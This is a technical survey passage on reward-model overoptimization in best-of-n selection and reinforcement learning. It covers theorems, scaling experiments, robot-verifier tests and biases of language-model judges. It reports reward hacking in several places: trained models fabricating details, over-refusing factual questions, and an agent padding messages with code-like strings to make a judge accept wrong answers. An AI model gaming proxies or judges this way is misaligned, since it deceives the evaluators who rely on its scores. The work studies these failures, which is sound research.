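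*Whether or Where?* (2026) reports simulations that match this pattern, with up to 512 samples and six levels of correlation between score and quality. Quality never fell under normal noise and plateaued under Laplace noise. With t-distributed noise of 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, quality fell at all six correlations, though less at higher ones. With 30 degrees of freedom, which is close to normal, quality did not fall within 512 samples. The simulations also varied the size of the error from one answer to another. In the worst of these cases, best-of-n became worse than a random pick, and one failing score still had a ranking accuracy of 0.828.

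El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimizing the measure is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which one applies. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a related result for keeping only answers that score above a threshold t. They assume that error and quality are independent, that the error is subexponential (slightly stronger than heavy-tailed), and that quality has a finite average and a sufficiently lighter tail than the error. Under these assumptions, as t rises, the average quality of the accepted answers returns to the base model's average but does not go below it, so extreme selection wastes computation but leaves the user no worse off than a single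 sample would. If the error is independent and its tail is lighter than any exponential, and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead grows without limit.

The weak point of these results is the assumption that error is independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues say that real errors probably violate it and that the obvious ways of weakening it make the theorems false. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption and finds that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when true quality and error are both light-tailed. This finding isn't a general guarantee for best-of-n. In the example of right and wrong answers with different spreads, all the tails are normal, but accuracy still falls to zero because the size of the error depends on whether the answer is right.

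### What a limit on KL divergence does not prevent

Developers often limit the KL divergence from the base model during reinforcement learning, hoping that the reward model stays reliable nearby. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when the base model's proxy scores are heavy-tailed with a finite average and depend only on the finished text. Under these conditions, for any average score, however high, and any positive KL limit, however small, some policy (a distribution over answers) reaches that score within the limit. The theorem doesn't assume independence.

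The construction picks a very high score t and raises the probability of exceeding it from p to c/t. This raises the average score by at least about c, and the KL divergence from the original distribution is roughly (c/t)·ln(c/(t·p)). How this divergence changes as t grows depends on the tail of the score distribution.

- If p = 1/t³, a heavy tail, the cost shrinks toward zero. For c = 10 and t = 10,000, it is about 0.02 nats, a tenth of the cost of best-of-2.
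- If p = e^(−t), the cost settles at c, or 10 nats.
- If p falls like a normal tail, the cost is about ct/2, which grows without limit.

In the heavy-tailed case, the policy answers almost exactly like the base model but very rarely produces an answer with an enormous score. Kwa and colleagues show that if true quality is light-tailed, the policy's average true quality ends up no higher than the base model's as the KL divergence goes to zero.

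This proves only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues note that other policies also score highly, and that the training process affects which of them reinforcement learning reaches. Best-of-n would need at least a billion samples to raise a probability from one in a trillion to one in a thousand, as in the example. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) similarly finds that if the tails of the score shrink at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ, best-of-n raises the score by at most order (ln n)^(1/θ), so the severe form of the problem does not arise. The result does not cover power-law tails such as 1/t³, and it does not bound the loss of quality.

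Kwa and colleagues tested two real reward models for heavy-tailed errors, one built on Pythia-1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. On 16,000 texts from the chat model Llama 7B, Starling's scores looked roughly normal. On random strings of tokens the evidence was ambiguous. When they searched for inputs that Starling would score highly, the best one scored about 1.9 points above the base model's average. But Llama was so unlikely to write it that producing it 1% of the time would require more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points. Neither model showed a clear heavy tail, but the sample is small, light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors, and the researchers could not search the whole space of possible texts.

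### How many times quality can turn

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, as n grows, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. They assume that no two answers share a score, that scores have been converted to percentiles, and that true quality is bounded. Converting to percentiles loses little, since best-of-n uses only the ranking. The bound is natural for ratings on a fixed scale, but it rules out models with unbounded quality, such as the normal one above.

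Four patterns are then possible, depending on whether true quality rises or falls with the proxy score at the very bottom and the very top of the ranking.

| Pattern | Quality at the bottom | Quality at the top | Effect of increasing n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises with score | Rises with score | Quality always rises |
| Reward hacking | Rises | Falls | Quality rises, then falls |
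| Reward grokking | Falls | Rises | Quality falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Falls | Falls | Quality always falls |

The theorem that Khalaf and colleagues titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" limits the curve of true quality to four patterns, one of which is steady improvement. An imperfect proxy therefore does not always lead to a fall, despite the title. A noisy score still gives steady improvement if average quality keeps rising with the score, and a fall follows only if average quality starts to drop at high scores.

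Even that limit is too strong as stated. Let average quality at percentile u be u − 0.8u²⁰ + u¹⁰⁰⁰, which is bounded and never negative. It rises over most of the range, dips among the top few percent, and shoots up at the very top. The average of uᵏ under best-of-n is n/(n+k), so

$$Q(n) = \frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{0.8\,n}{n+20} + \frac{n}{n+1000}$$

True quality is 0.46 at n = 1 and 0.68 at n = 5. It falls to 0.41 near n = 120 and then climbs past 1. The curve has two turning points even though quality rises with the score at both ends of the score range. The proof that this condition guarantees steady improvement fails because it applies a rule about the sign changes of one fixed function to a function that changes with n.

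A weaker version does hold when q(u) is smooth. Integrating by parts and differentiating with respect to n gives

$$Q'(n) = \int_0^1 q'(u)\,\ln(1/u)\,u^n\,du$$

Here the function that multiplies uⁿ is fixed, so the rule applies: Q(n) can change direction no more times than average quality does as the score percentile rises. If quality climbs to a peak and then drops, Q(n) has at most one peak. Khalaf and colleagues assume this ordinary case when they search numerically for the hacking threshold. If quality has a more complicated relation to the score, Q(n) may dip and then recover, and someone who tests only a few values of n could mistake the dip for a permanent decline.

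### Whether best-of-n is the best way to select

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study what true quality any selection method can guarantee when the score is known only to be fairly accurate on typical answers. They write ε² for the score's average squared error on the base model's answers. They compare each method with a better policy, such as one that gives only correct answers, and measure how far the method falls short in average true quality.

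The result depends on *coverage*, the probability the base model gives to good answers. Huang and colleagues define a coefficient C as the average, over the better policy's answers, of that policy's probability divided by the base model's. C is larger when good answers are harder to find. If the better policy is the base model restricted to its correct answers, and these make up 10% of its output, C is 10. They prove that for any selection method there are cases where it falls short of the better policy by at least ¼·C^(1/2)·ε. With C = 16 and a typical error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss in those cases is at least 0.05, and more sampling cannot remove it.

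For best-of-n, ignoring constants, they bound the shortfall by

$$R \cdot \frac{C \ln(R/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

where R is the highest possible quality. The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows because best-of-n makes each answer at most n times as likely, so the average squared error among the winners can be up to n times ε². Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss really does grow this way, apart from logarithmic factors.

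A larger n therefore makes best-of-n more likely to find a good answer, but also more likely to pick one with a flawed score. Even with the best n, the worst-case shortfall scales with ε^(2/3) instead of ε. For ε = 0.001, that is 0.01 instead of 0.001, a tenfold difference before constants. Huang and colleagues give a more cautious algorithm whose worst-case shortfall scales with ε. These worst-case results don't show how best-of-n performs with a typical reward model.

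Best-of-n does nearly as well as any method at matching a better policy when that policy never makes an answer much more likely than the base model does. This condition applies to questions with only right and wrong answers, where restricting the base model to right answers multiplies the probability of each by the same factor. All the main tasks that Huang and colleagues tested were of this kind, and they suspect this is why their algorithm's advantage over best-of-n was often not statistically significant.

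*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) argues that the original analysis, which Block co-wrote, measured the wrong things.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | High average true quality | High win rate against the base model |
| Error of the score | Average squared error | Share of answer pairs that the score orders wrongly |
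| Best-of-n with the best n | Suboptimal in general | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-n with very large n | Quality can fall | Win rate can fall |

Sriraman and Block argue for measuring a reward model's error by how often it orders pairs of answers wrongly, rather than by squared error. Reward models learn from comparisons, and doubling every score creates a large squared error without changing any selection. A score can also have a tiny squared error and still order many pairs wrongly, if the answers in those pairs are almost equally good. They prove that a small error on one measure does not guarantee a small error on the other.

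Whether the aim is a high average score or a high win rate matters just as much. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worth 100 points and the rest between 0 and 1. A method that always returns the rare answer averages 100 points, and one that always returns the best of the rest averages about 1. Their win rates against the base model are 99.95% and 99.9%. The proof that best-of-n is suboptimal relies on valuable answers that the base model rarely gives, and missing them hardly affects the win rate. Sriraman and Block therefore describe the two results as compatible.

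Win rate is the more natural aim for chat, where the only evidence is which of two answers people prefer. It is a poor aim when some mistakes do far more harm than others, since a method that wins 95% of comparisons may give a dangerous answer in the other 5%. Sriraman and Block also prove that small pairwise error doesn't guarantee high average quality.

In both analyses, too large an n can do harm. In Sriraman and Block's bound, the part due to the score's errors grows roughly as n times the share of pairs the score orders wrongly. The score that failed in its top 5% orders 5% of pairs wrongly, so this product reaches 1 at n = 20, between the peak in true quality at n = 6 and the point near n = 31 where best-of-n becomes worse than a random pick. The bound leaves out constants, so it indicates only roughly how large an n is harmful and can't locate the peak. Huang and colleagues warn that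 in practice it may be impossible to know where the decline begins, especially for an individual prompt.

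## Experiments on best-of-n selection against reward models

To find where the decline begins, researchers need ratings of the selected answers at many values of n, and human ratings are expensive. Stiennon and colleagues collected them for summaries in 2020. Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a reward model, and several later experiments follow their design.

### The founding experiment

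The gold reward came from a 6-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT. A 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of prompts. The gold model scored both answers, and the higher-scoring one always counted as preferred. This produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons, of which Gao and colleagues held back a tenth for testing.

The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the other 90,000 comparisons. They then ran best-of-n with each proxy and measured the gold scores of the winning answers. The proxies learned about the gold reward only through these comparisons, but the researchers could check the gold score of any answer.

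Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose with n and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. The gold scores closely followed the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here R is the gain in gold score over a single sample, in standard deviations, and the KL divergence is ln n − (n−1)/n. The coefficient α is the slope at d = 0, and β sets how fast the slope shrinks. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) with a height of α²/(4β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is 1.0 at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 nats.

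| n | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

This curve is very flat near its peak, so any n between 30 and 1,000 gives at least 95% of the maximum gain. Best-of-16 gives 90% of the maximum with about a ninth of the computation needed at the peak.

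Gao and colleagues did not derive this formula from a theory. They tried several formulas and kept the one that fitted best. They chose it using data only up to n = 1,000, and it also predicted the gold scores well when they later ran best-of-n with n up to 60,000. This is much better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data they used to choose it. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

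Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, derive a formula of the same shape for exponential tilting. For a small KL divergence K, the gain in quality is approximately A√K + BK. A is √2 times the covariance of score and quality, divided by the standard deviation of the score. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, A is √2 times their correlation, so α = 1 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71. B depends on the quality of answers far from the average score and on how skewed the scores are.

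They measured quality with repeated human ratings of summaries, translations and other texts. Forecasts with both terms were more accurate than forecasts with A alone. But the evidence covers only very weak selection, because Choi and colleagues checked the formula up to 0.1 nats and best-of-2 already uses up to 0.19. They also warn that a negative B means the gain is starting to level off, but doesn't imply that quality will eventually fall.

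The smooth curve is an average, and results for single prompts can look different. Gao and colleagues list the winners for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000, the winner was a sentence about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, which scored 0.55. The n that is best on average may therefore be a bad choice for a particular prompt.

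### What moves the peak

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked higher and at larger n. The position of the peak is very sensitive to β. With α = 1, doubling β from 0.25 to 0.5 moves the peak from n = 147 to about n = 6 and halves its height. Halving β to 0.125 moves the peak to about n = 24 million, which is too many samples to draw in practice.

An experiment that finds no decline is therefore compatible with the formula. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, ran best-of-n on 1,000 prompts with base models and proxies of 1 to 2 billion parameters. Their gold reward was the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models. The gold score did not rise and then fall at any point up to n = 256, where the KL divergence from the base model is at most about 4.5 nats.

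Some of the gain in proxy score still had no matching gain in gold score. Wang and colleagues calculated that at n = 64 this share averaged 0.42 for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons, 0.25 for 20,000 and 0.17 for 80,000. In this range, more training data made selection considerably more efficient, even though gold scores showed no sign of declining.

The proxy's own scores don't show this waste. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three reward models at up to n = 405. The standard model scored its selected responses higher than the other two scored theirs, but a separate gold model scored the standard model's selections lowest.

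Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons helped a lot, but training four times on the same ones did not help. The size of the model that writes the answers mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from selection than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, presumably because its answers were better to begin with, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

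### How much selection a given amount of data supports

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If the reward model has learned from M comparisons and selection may use K nats, the largest achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Stronger selection soon stops helping when there is little data, and more data helps little when selection is weak.

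The proof uses a simplified model in which every possible answer has a quality drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and suits a given prompt with probability p. A chooser sees the results of M comparisons and picks a suitable answer. The base policy's choice does not depend on quality. The proof of the upper bound has two independent parts.

1. *Selection.* Under the base policy, the quality of the chosen answer is at most as spread out as a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A standard inequality then says that a policy K nats away can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. The best choice of t gives σ√(2K), the same limit that Mroueh proved.
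2. *Data.* M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. They carry no information about any other answer, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. Of the compared answers, at most 2pM on average suit the prompt. Even someone who knew the exact quality of each could do no better than the best of them, which averages at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

Aouad and colleagues show that a chooser can come close to these limits. They pick about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which gives a complete ranking. The chooser then draws a random group of about e^K suitable answers and returns the highest-ranked one. This uses at most K nats and, when both budgets are large, gains nearly the smaller of σ√(2K) and σ√(2 ln(p√(2M))). For a fixed p, the upper and lower limits then differ by a factor of at most about √2. The same law holds for noisy comparisons if there are enough of them.

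Because of the logarithm, the data limit rises slowly with more data. With p = 1, it is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by 37%.

Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in step with log(pM). For best-of-n, where K is close to ln n − 1, that means increasing n in proportion to the number of comparisons. The rule does not determine a specific n. For 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the data limit takes over at 13.3 nats in the upper bound (n of about 1.6 million) and at 6.7 nats in the lower bound (n of about 2,100).

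The theory also doesn't predict that more selection will lower quality. Its proxy is the exact expected quality of each answer given the comparisons, so average quality always equals average proxy score, and more selection can at worst leave quality unchanged. Quality falls only if the reward model's scores differ from this expected quality, as those of trained neural networks do.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts that people had sent to a public chatbot comparison site and sampled 600 answers to each, arranged in 300 pairs. They raised M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached at any n up to 8,192.

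They fitted four formulas to the results from ten values of M, each with a free intercept and slope. The table shows the share of the variation that each formula explained for best-of-n. In the noisy condition, the gold model's preferences were sampled with probabilities that depended on the difference in score, and about a third of the labels flipped.

| Proxy and labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
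|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

With exact labels, the square-root-logarithmic formula explained 0.989 of the variance for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy and 0.972 for the 4-billion-parameter one. Exponential tilting gave nearly the same figures as best-of-n.

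These fits clearly rule out a gain proportional to M or √M, but they are much weaker evidence on whether the gain grows as √log M or log M. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the latter two curves have almost the same shape. If they agree at both ends, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. The difference in fit was not significant for the smallest proxy, and log M fitted slightly better with noisy labels. With exact labels, √log M fitted significantly better for both larger proxies.

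The fits also test only the part of the law about data, since they include M but not K. Aouad and colleagues chose the best n for each proxy by looking at gold scores, which a developer with a real reward model can't do, so the recorded gains are those of a perfectly tuned n. The formula still fitted well even though the gold scores on four sample prompts were visibly lopsided, not normal as the theory assumes.

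### Best-of-n compared with reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues also optimized against the same kinds of proxies with reinforcement learning. The gold score again rose and then fell, but along a different curve:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Because ln d grows slowly, the reinforcement learning curve bends down much later than the one for best-of-n. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence to reach the same gain, and its gold score began to fall at a much larger KL divergence. Each reinforcement learning step changes a model that earlier steps have already changed, and the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, rather than with the logarithm of n as in best-of-n.

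*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same logarithmic formula fits methods that train a model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 as a proxy for true quality.

A KL limit of 10 nats, for example, is therefore not equivalent for the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL divergence, the methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two scores but peaked at a higher gold score. A penalty on KL divergence did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. It acted like stopping training earlier, although the researchers caution that this result may depend on their settings.

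Wang and colleagues compared best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning using the same proxies. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the models had a KL divergence of 112 to 261 nats from their starting points. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in gold score. The gold score had levelled off without falling much, which the researchers attributed to their KL penalty. At 4 nats, which reinforcement learning passes early in training, the unmatched share was no larger for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n.

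| Model that answers | Proxy built on | Unbacked share, best-of-n | Unbacked share, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.28 | −0.14 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.34 | 0.17 |

A negative share means the gold score rose by more than the proxy score. In three of the four pairings, reinforcement learning turned more of its proxy gain into gold gain than best-of-n did. It ended up with more proxy gain unmatched by gold gain because it ran for much longer.

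Models trained against the Qwen proxy invented details about nonexistent laws, novels and companies in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95% before training. Models trained against the Llama proxy mostly stopped inventing details, but left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%.

Human judges have not consistently preferred either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a study of simulated human feedback, the win rate with human judges was 44% for the starting model, 51% for best-of-16 and 55% for reinforcement learning. In *WebGPT*, best-of-64 did better than reinforcement learning, but the two studies used different tasks, models and values of n.

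### Selecting robot actions with a faulty simulator

All of these experiments except the human comparisons rely on a model to judge answer quality. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) could observe the outcome directly, because the task was to move objects with a simulated robot arm. A vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, proposed n short sequences of movements. A verifier simulated each sequence and scored it, weighting safety and progress on the task equally. The robot carried out the first five control steps of the highest-scoring sequence, and then the process repeated.

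The researchers put errors into the verifier's simulator but not into the simulated world in which the robot acted. In one condition, the verifier misjudged object positions by about 10 centimetres. In another, its simulated arm responded too weakly to commands, and in the third, too strongly. An episode counted as a safe completion if the robot finished the task without breaking a constraint, such as a requirement to avoid a human hand.

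An episode could last 200 control steps and so include up to 40 selections. At n = 75, each selection adds up to 3.3 nats, for a total of up to 133 nats, which is as far as some of Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs went.

| Tasks and verifier error | n | Safe completions | Episodes with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 cases, perfect verifier | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
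| All 60 cases, average of the three errors | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
| Hardest human-safety tasks, arm too responsive | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Easiest obstacle tasks, arm too responsive | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% |
| Handing over a soda can, wrong positions | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |

Across all 60 cases, the faulty verifiers still helped. They achieved about half of a perfect verifier's improvement in safe completions, but only a fifth of its reduction in violations.

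Khattar and colleagues acknowledge that they picked the groups with sharp declines after seeing the results, and that these groups overlap and illustrate a pattern without independently confirming it. Picking groups this way matters because 60 cases and three kinds of error give 180 curves, and with ten episodes per point some will drop sharply by chance. In the soda task, successes fell from five in ten to one in ten. In the human-safety group, they fell from 41 in 50 to 35 in 50, about 1.4 standard errors.

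With 18 repetitions instead of 10, safe completions in the human-safety group still fell from 77% to 64%, while the rate with a perfect verifier stayed above 80%. This makes the decline more believable, although the 18 repetitions probably include the original 10. The decline in the obstacle group was weaker in the larger run.

Even if the decline in the human-safety group is real, it is not a clear case of overoptimization, because the average predicted score of the chosen movements also fell between n = 30 and n = 75. The predicted score can fall because different choices lead the robot into different situations, some with no good options. The easiest obstacle tasks with wrong object positions are a clearer case. In those tasks, the predicted score rose from 0.182 to 0.202, while the score from an accurate simulator fell from 0.0229 to 0.0217 and safe completions from 32% to 20%.

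The best evidence for the mechanism comes from single decisions. Khattar and colleagues took saved decisions with 75 candidates each and applied a cautious rule to the first n. The rule discards every candidate for which the verifier predicts a violation and picks the one with the highest task score from the rest. With wrong object positions, it chose a movement that was in fact unsafe 95 times at n = 5 and 161 times at n = 75. Unlike the episode results, this comparison holds the situations fixed. It slightly favours small n, because the count leaves out 268 decisions in which the rule found no acceptable candidate at n = 5.

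### What a synthetic gold model leaves out

The experiments with gold models measure loss as the difference between selecting on the proxy and selecting on the gold score. Leo Gao, posting as leogao in a forum discussion of his paper, described three gaps between a reward model's score and what people want.

- The reward model is less reliable on answers unlike those in its training data.
- It does not capture the training data perfectly.
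- The data do not perfectly reflect what people want, because labelers sometimes prefer an answer that only looks good.

A synthetic gold model's labels are correct by definition, so experiments that use one leave out the third gap. leogao thought this gap plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of giving an AI system the right objective. The paper's example of the gap is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

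The riddle about holes and water shows how the omission can distort a curve. The natural answer is a sponge, but the gold model gave a higher score to the sentence about potholes, so going from n = 10 to n = 30,000 counts as an improvement on this prompt. If a gold model and its proxies share a weakness, selection that exploits it raises both scores, and the measured peak comes at too large an n. Gao and colleagues mention correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not transfer.

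The small size of the proxies distorts the results in the opposite direction. They were 2 to 2,000 times smaller than the gold model, and the gold score peaks early when the proxy is small. A developer can use a much larger reward model, so the decline may come later in practice than in the experiment. No one has measured how these two distortions compare in size.

Wang and colleagues tried to reduce the first distortion by averaging gold models built on two model families. The two models agreed on 91.4% of pairs, and judges from a third family agreed with their average on about 86%. This makes the results less likely to reflect a quirk of one model family, but it can't reveal an error that all the models learned from similar human data.

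*AlpacaFarm* gives a rough idea of how much worse results can be with simulated preferences than with human ones. Reinforcement learning on real human preferences raised the human-judged win rate from 44% to 55%. Training on preferences from GPT-4 raised it only to 50%, and training on a simulation designed to imitate the variability of human annotators left it at 43%. These results come from training, not best-of-n, but both methods depend on the same kind of score.

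## Language-model judges as the score being optimized

A reward model computes a score with many decimal places and normally gives the same answer the same score each time. A language-model judge writes its grade as text, usually a whole number or a yes or no, and may grade the same answer differently on the next run.

When a judge works through a rubric, it usually decides for each criterion whether answer y to prompt x meets it, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. The score is then

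$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

where z_k is 1 if the judge finds criterion k met and 0 if not, and w_k is the weight of that criterion. With three criteria weighted 5, 3 and 2, an answer can get only seven different scores, however many answers the model writes.

### How ties limit selection

Landesberg had GPT-5 grade, on a scale from 0 to 100, four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. GPT-5 used only about 20 different grades. Two answers to the same prompt got the same grade 67% of the time, while the reference labels tied only 16% of the time. In a subset of 500 prompts, at least two answers shared the highest grade in 99% of cases. When that happens, best-of-n has to choose among the top answers at random.

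If a judge gives 30% of the answers to some prompt a 9 and never gives a 10, the chance that at least one of 16 samples gets a 9 is 99.7%. A larger n changes almost nothing, because the winner is a random draw from the answers graded 9. The KL divergence levels off at ln(1/0.3), or 1.20 nats, and quality levels off at the average quality of the answers graded 9. Ties therefore limit both the harm and the benefit of a large n. If a fifth of the answers graded 9 are wrong, about a fifth of the winners are wrong at n = 16 and at n = 1,000.

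A finer scale reduces ties but doesn't always make the grades more accurate. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no verdict on each criterion with a rating from 0 to 10, ties became less common in all eight of their settings. But accuracy, measured against the majority verdict of three stronger models, fell in all four settings that used the larger of their two judges.

Comparing answers directly, instead of grading each one separately, also reduces ties. On 7,000 pairs, Landesberg found that it cut the tie rate from 59.8% to 3.9%. The judge could often tell apart answers that it had graded equally. Separate grades had tied on 3,662 pairs where the reference labels favoured one answer, and direct comparison picked that answer in 78.5% of them.

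That advantage did not hold in a full best-of-4 test, in which the judge compared all six pairs for each prompt. GPT-4.1-mini captured 12.3% of the possible gain with comparisons and 26.2% with separate grades, while GPT-5 captured 68.6% and 79.8%. Comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. These tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain, but they give no reason to assume that pairwise judging is better for best-of-n.

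### What repeated judging removes

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how much judges vary by having GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini grade the same answers to 29 questions 50 times. Variation between runs on the same question made up 44.7% of the variance in grades, and differences between questions made up the rest. Random variation probably matters more in best-of-n, where all the candidates answer the same question and differ less in quality. In Landesberg's data, 74% of the variance in the judge's grades came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing among answers to one prompt.

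The error in a judge's grade has two parts, a bias B that recurs every time the judge grades that answer and a random error ε that changes from run to run. Averaging k grades divides the variance of ε by k and leaves B as it was. If B, ε and true quality V are normal and independent, best-of-n raises true quality by

$$\frac{m_n\,\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(B) + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)/k}}$$

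where m_n is the average highest of n standard normal draws, 1.77 for n = 16. The table uses invented values in which quality and total error both have a variance of 1.

| Grades averaged per answer | Gain from best-of-16, all error random | Gain from best-of-16, half random and half bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.40 |
| Unlimited | 1.77 | 1.44 |

Grading each answer once gives the same gain in both cases, so a developer can't tell from that test whether averaging will help.

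Random error in a judge's grades lets averaging break ties. If one answer gets an 8 in 70% of runs, another gets an 8 in 40%, and both get a 7 otherwise, single grades often tie but averages over many runs separate them. Averaging five grades per answer reduced the share of prompts with a tie at the top from 99% to 29% in Landesberg's 500-prompt subset. But the judge's accuracy in picking the best answer rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, which suggests that much of this judge's error remains after averaging. Regrading only the two leading answers, and only when their grades were close, gave 51.0% accuracy with 7.7 judge calls per prompt instead of 20.

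Scores also vary more between judges than between repeated runs of one judge. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran three judges ten times each. The standard deviation of an answer's score was about 0.05 between runs of one judge, and between 0.10 and 0.22 across the three judges, depending on the measure. Averaging ten runs would cut the variation between runs to about 0.016 and leave the variation between judges almost unchanged. Disagreement between judges affects best-of-n selection only when they favour different answers. Mistral-Large-3 averaged 0.075 more than GPT-4o Mini on one measure, but adding a constant to every score doesn't change which answer wins.

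A panel of different judges can cancel only the biases that its members don't share. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had three judges, two from the Qwen family and one from Gemma, grade programs written by a small Qwen model, and used hidden unit tests to identify the faulty ones. Requiring all three judges to approve a program would still let through 16.4% of the faulty programs, 2.4 times the rate expected if the judges' errors were independent.

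### Biases that selection amplifies

A judge's bias affects best-of-n only if the candidates differ in the feature the judge favours, and they nearly always differ in length. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that judges gave longer answers higher grades, both overall and on each quality they graded. If grade and length are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.3, the winner of best-of-16 is on average 0.53 standard deviations longer than a typical answer, and the winner of best-of-64 is 0.70 longer. Longer answers may also be better, so the correlation doesn't by itself prove a bias.

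The same difficulty arises with self-preference, which *Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines as a model's tendency to favour its own answers when judging. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a model may grade its own text highly because the text is better, so researchers need a separate measure of quality. *Play Favorites* used regression against human reference scores to estimate both self-bias and family bias, a preference for models related to the judge. Adding a separate length term for each judge left both estimates virtually unchanged, so a preference for long answers does not explain them.

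*Who Judges Matters* (2026) separates family preference from self-preference by never letting a judge score its own answers. It also records how probable each answer is under the judge model, to test whether that probability explains the family preference.

In ordinary best-of-n, one model writes all the candidates, so if the judge gives that model's family a fixed bonus, every score rises equally and the same answer wins. The bonus matters when a system chooses among answers from several models. It could also matter among one model's answers if it depends on how familiar the text is to the judge, because some candidates are closer than others to what the judge would have written. Best-of-n would then favour conventional wording.

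Zhou cites 2023 work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that both people and preference models sometimes choose a convincingly written answer over a correct one. Text can also mislead a judge without being persuasive. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) report in *Gaia2*, a test environment for AI agents, that an agent learned during reinforcement learning to fill its messages with increasingly complex code-like strings, which made the judge accept wrong answers. This happened in training, not in test-time selection.

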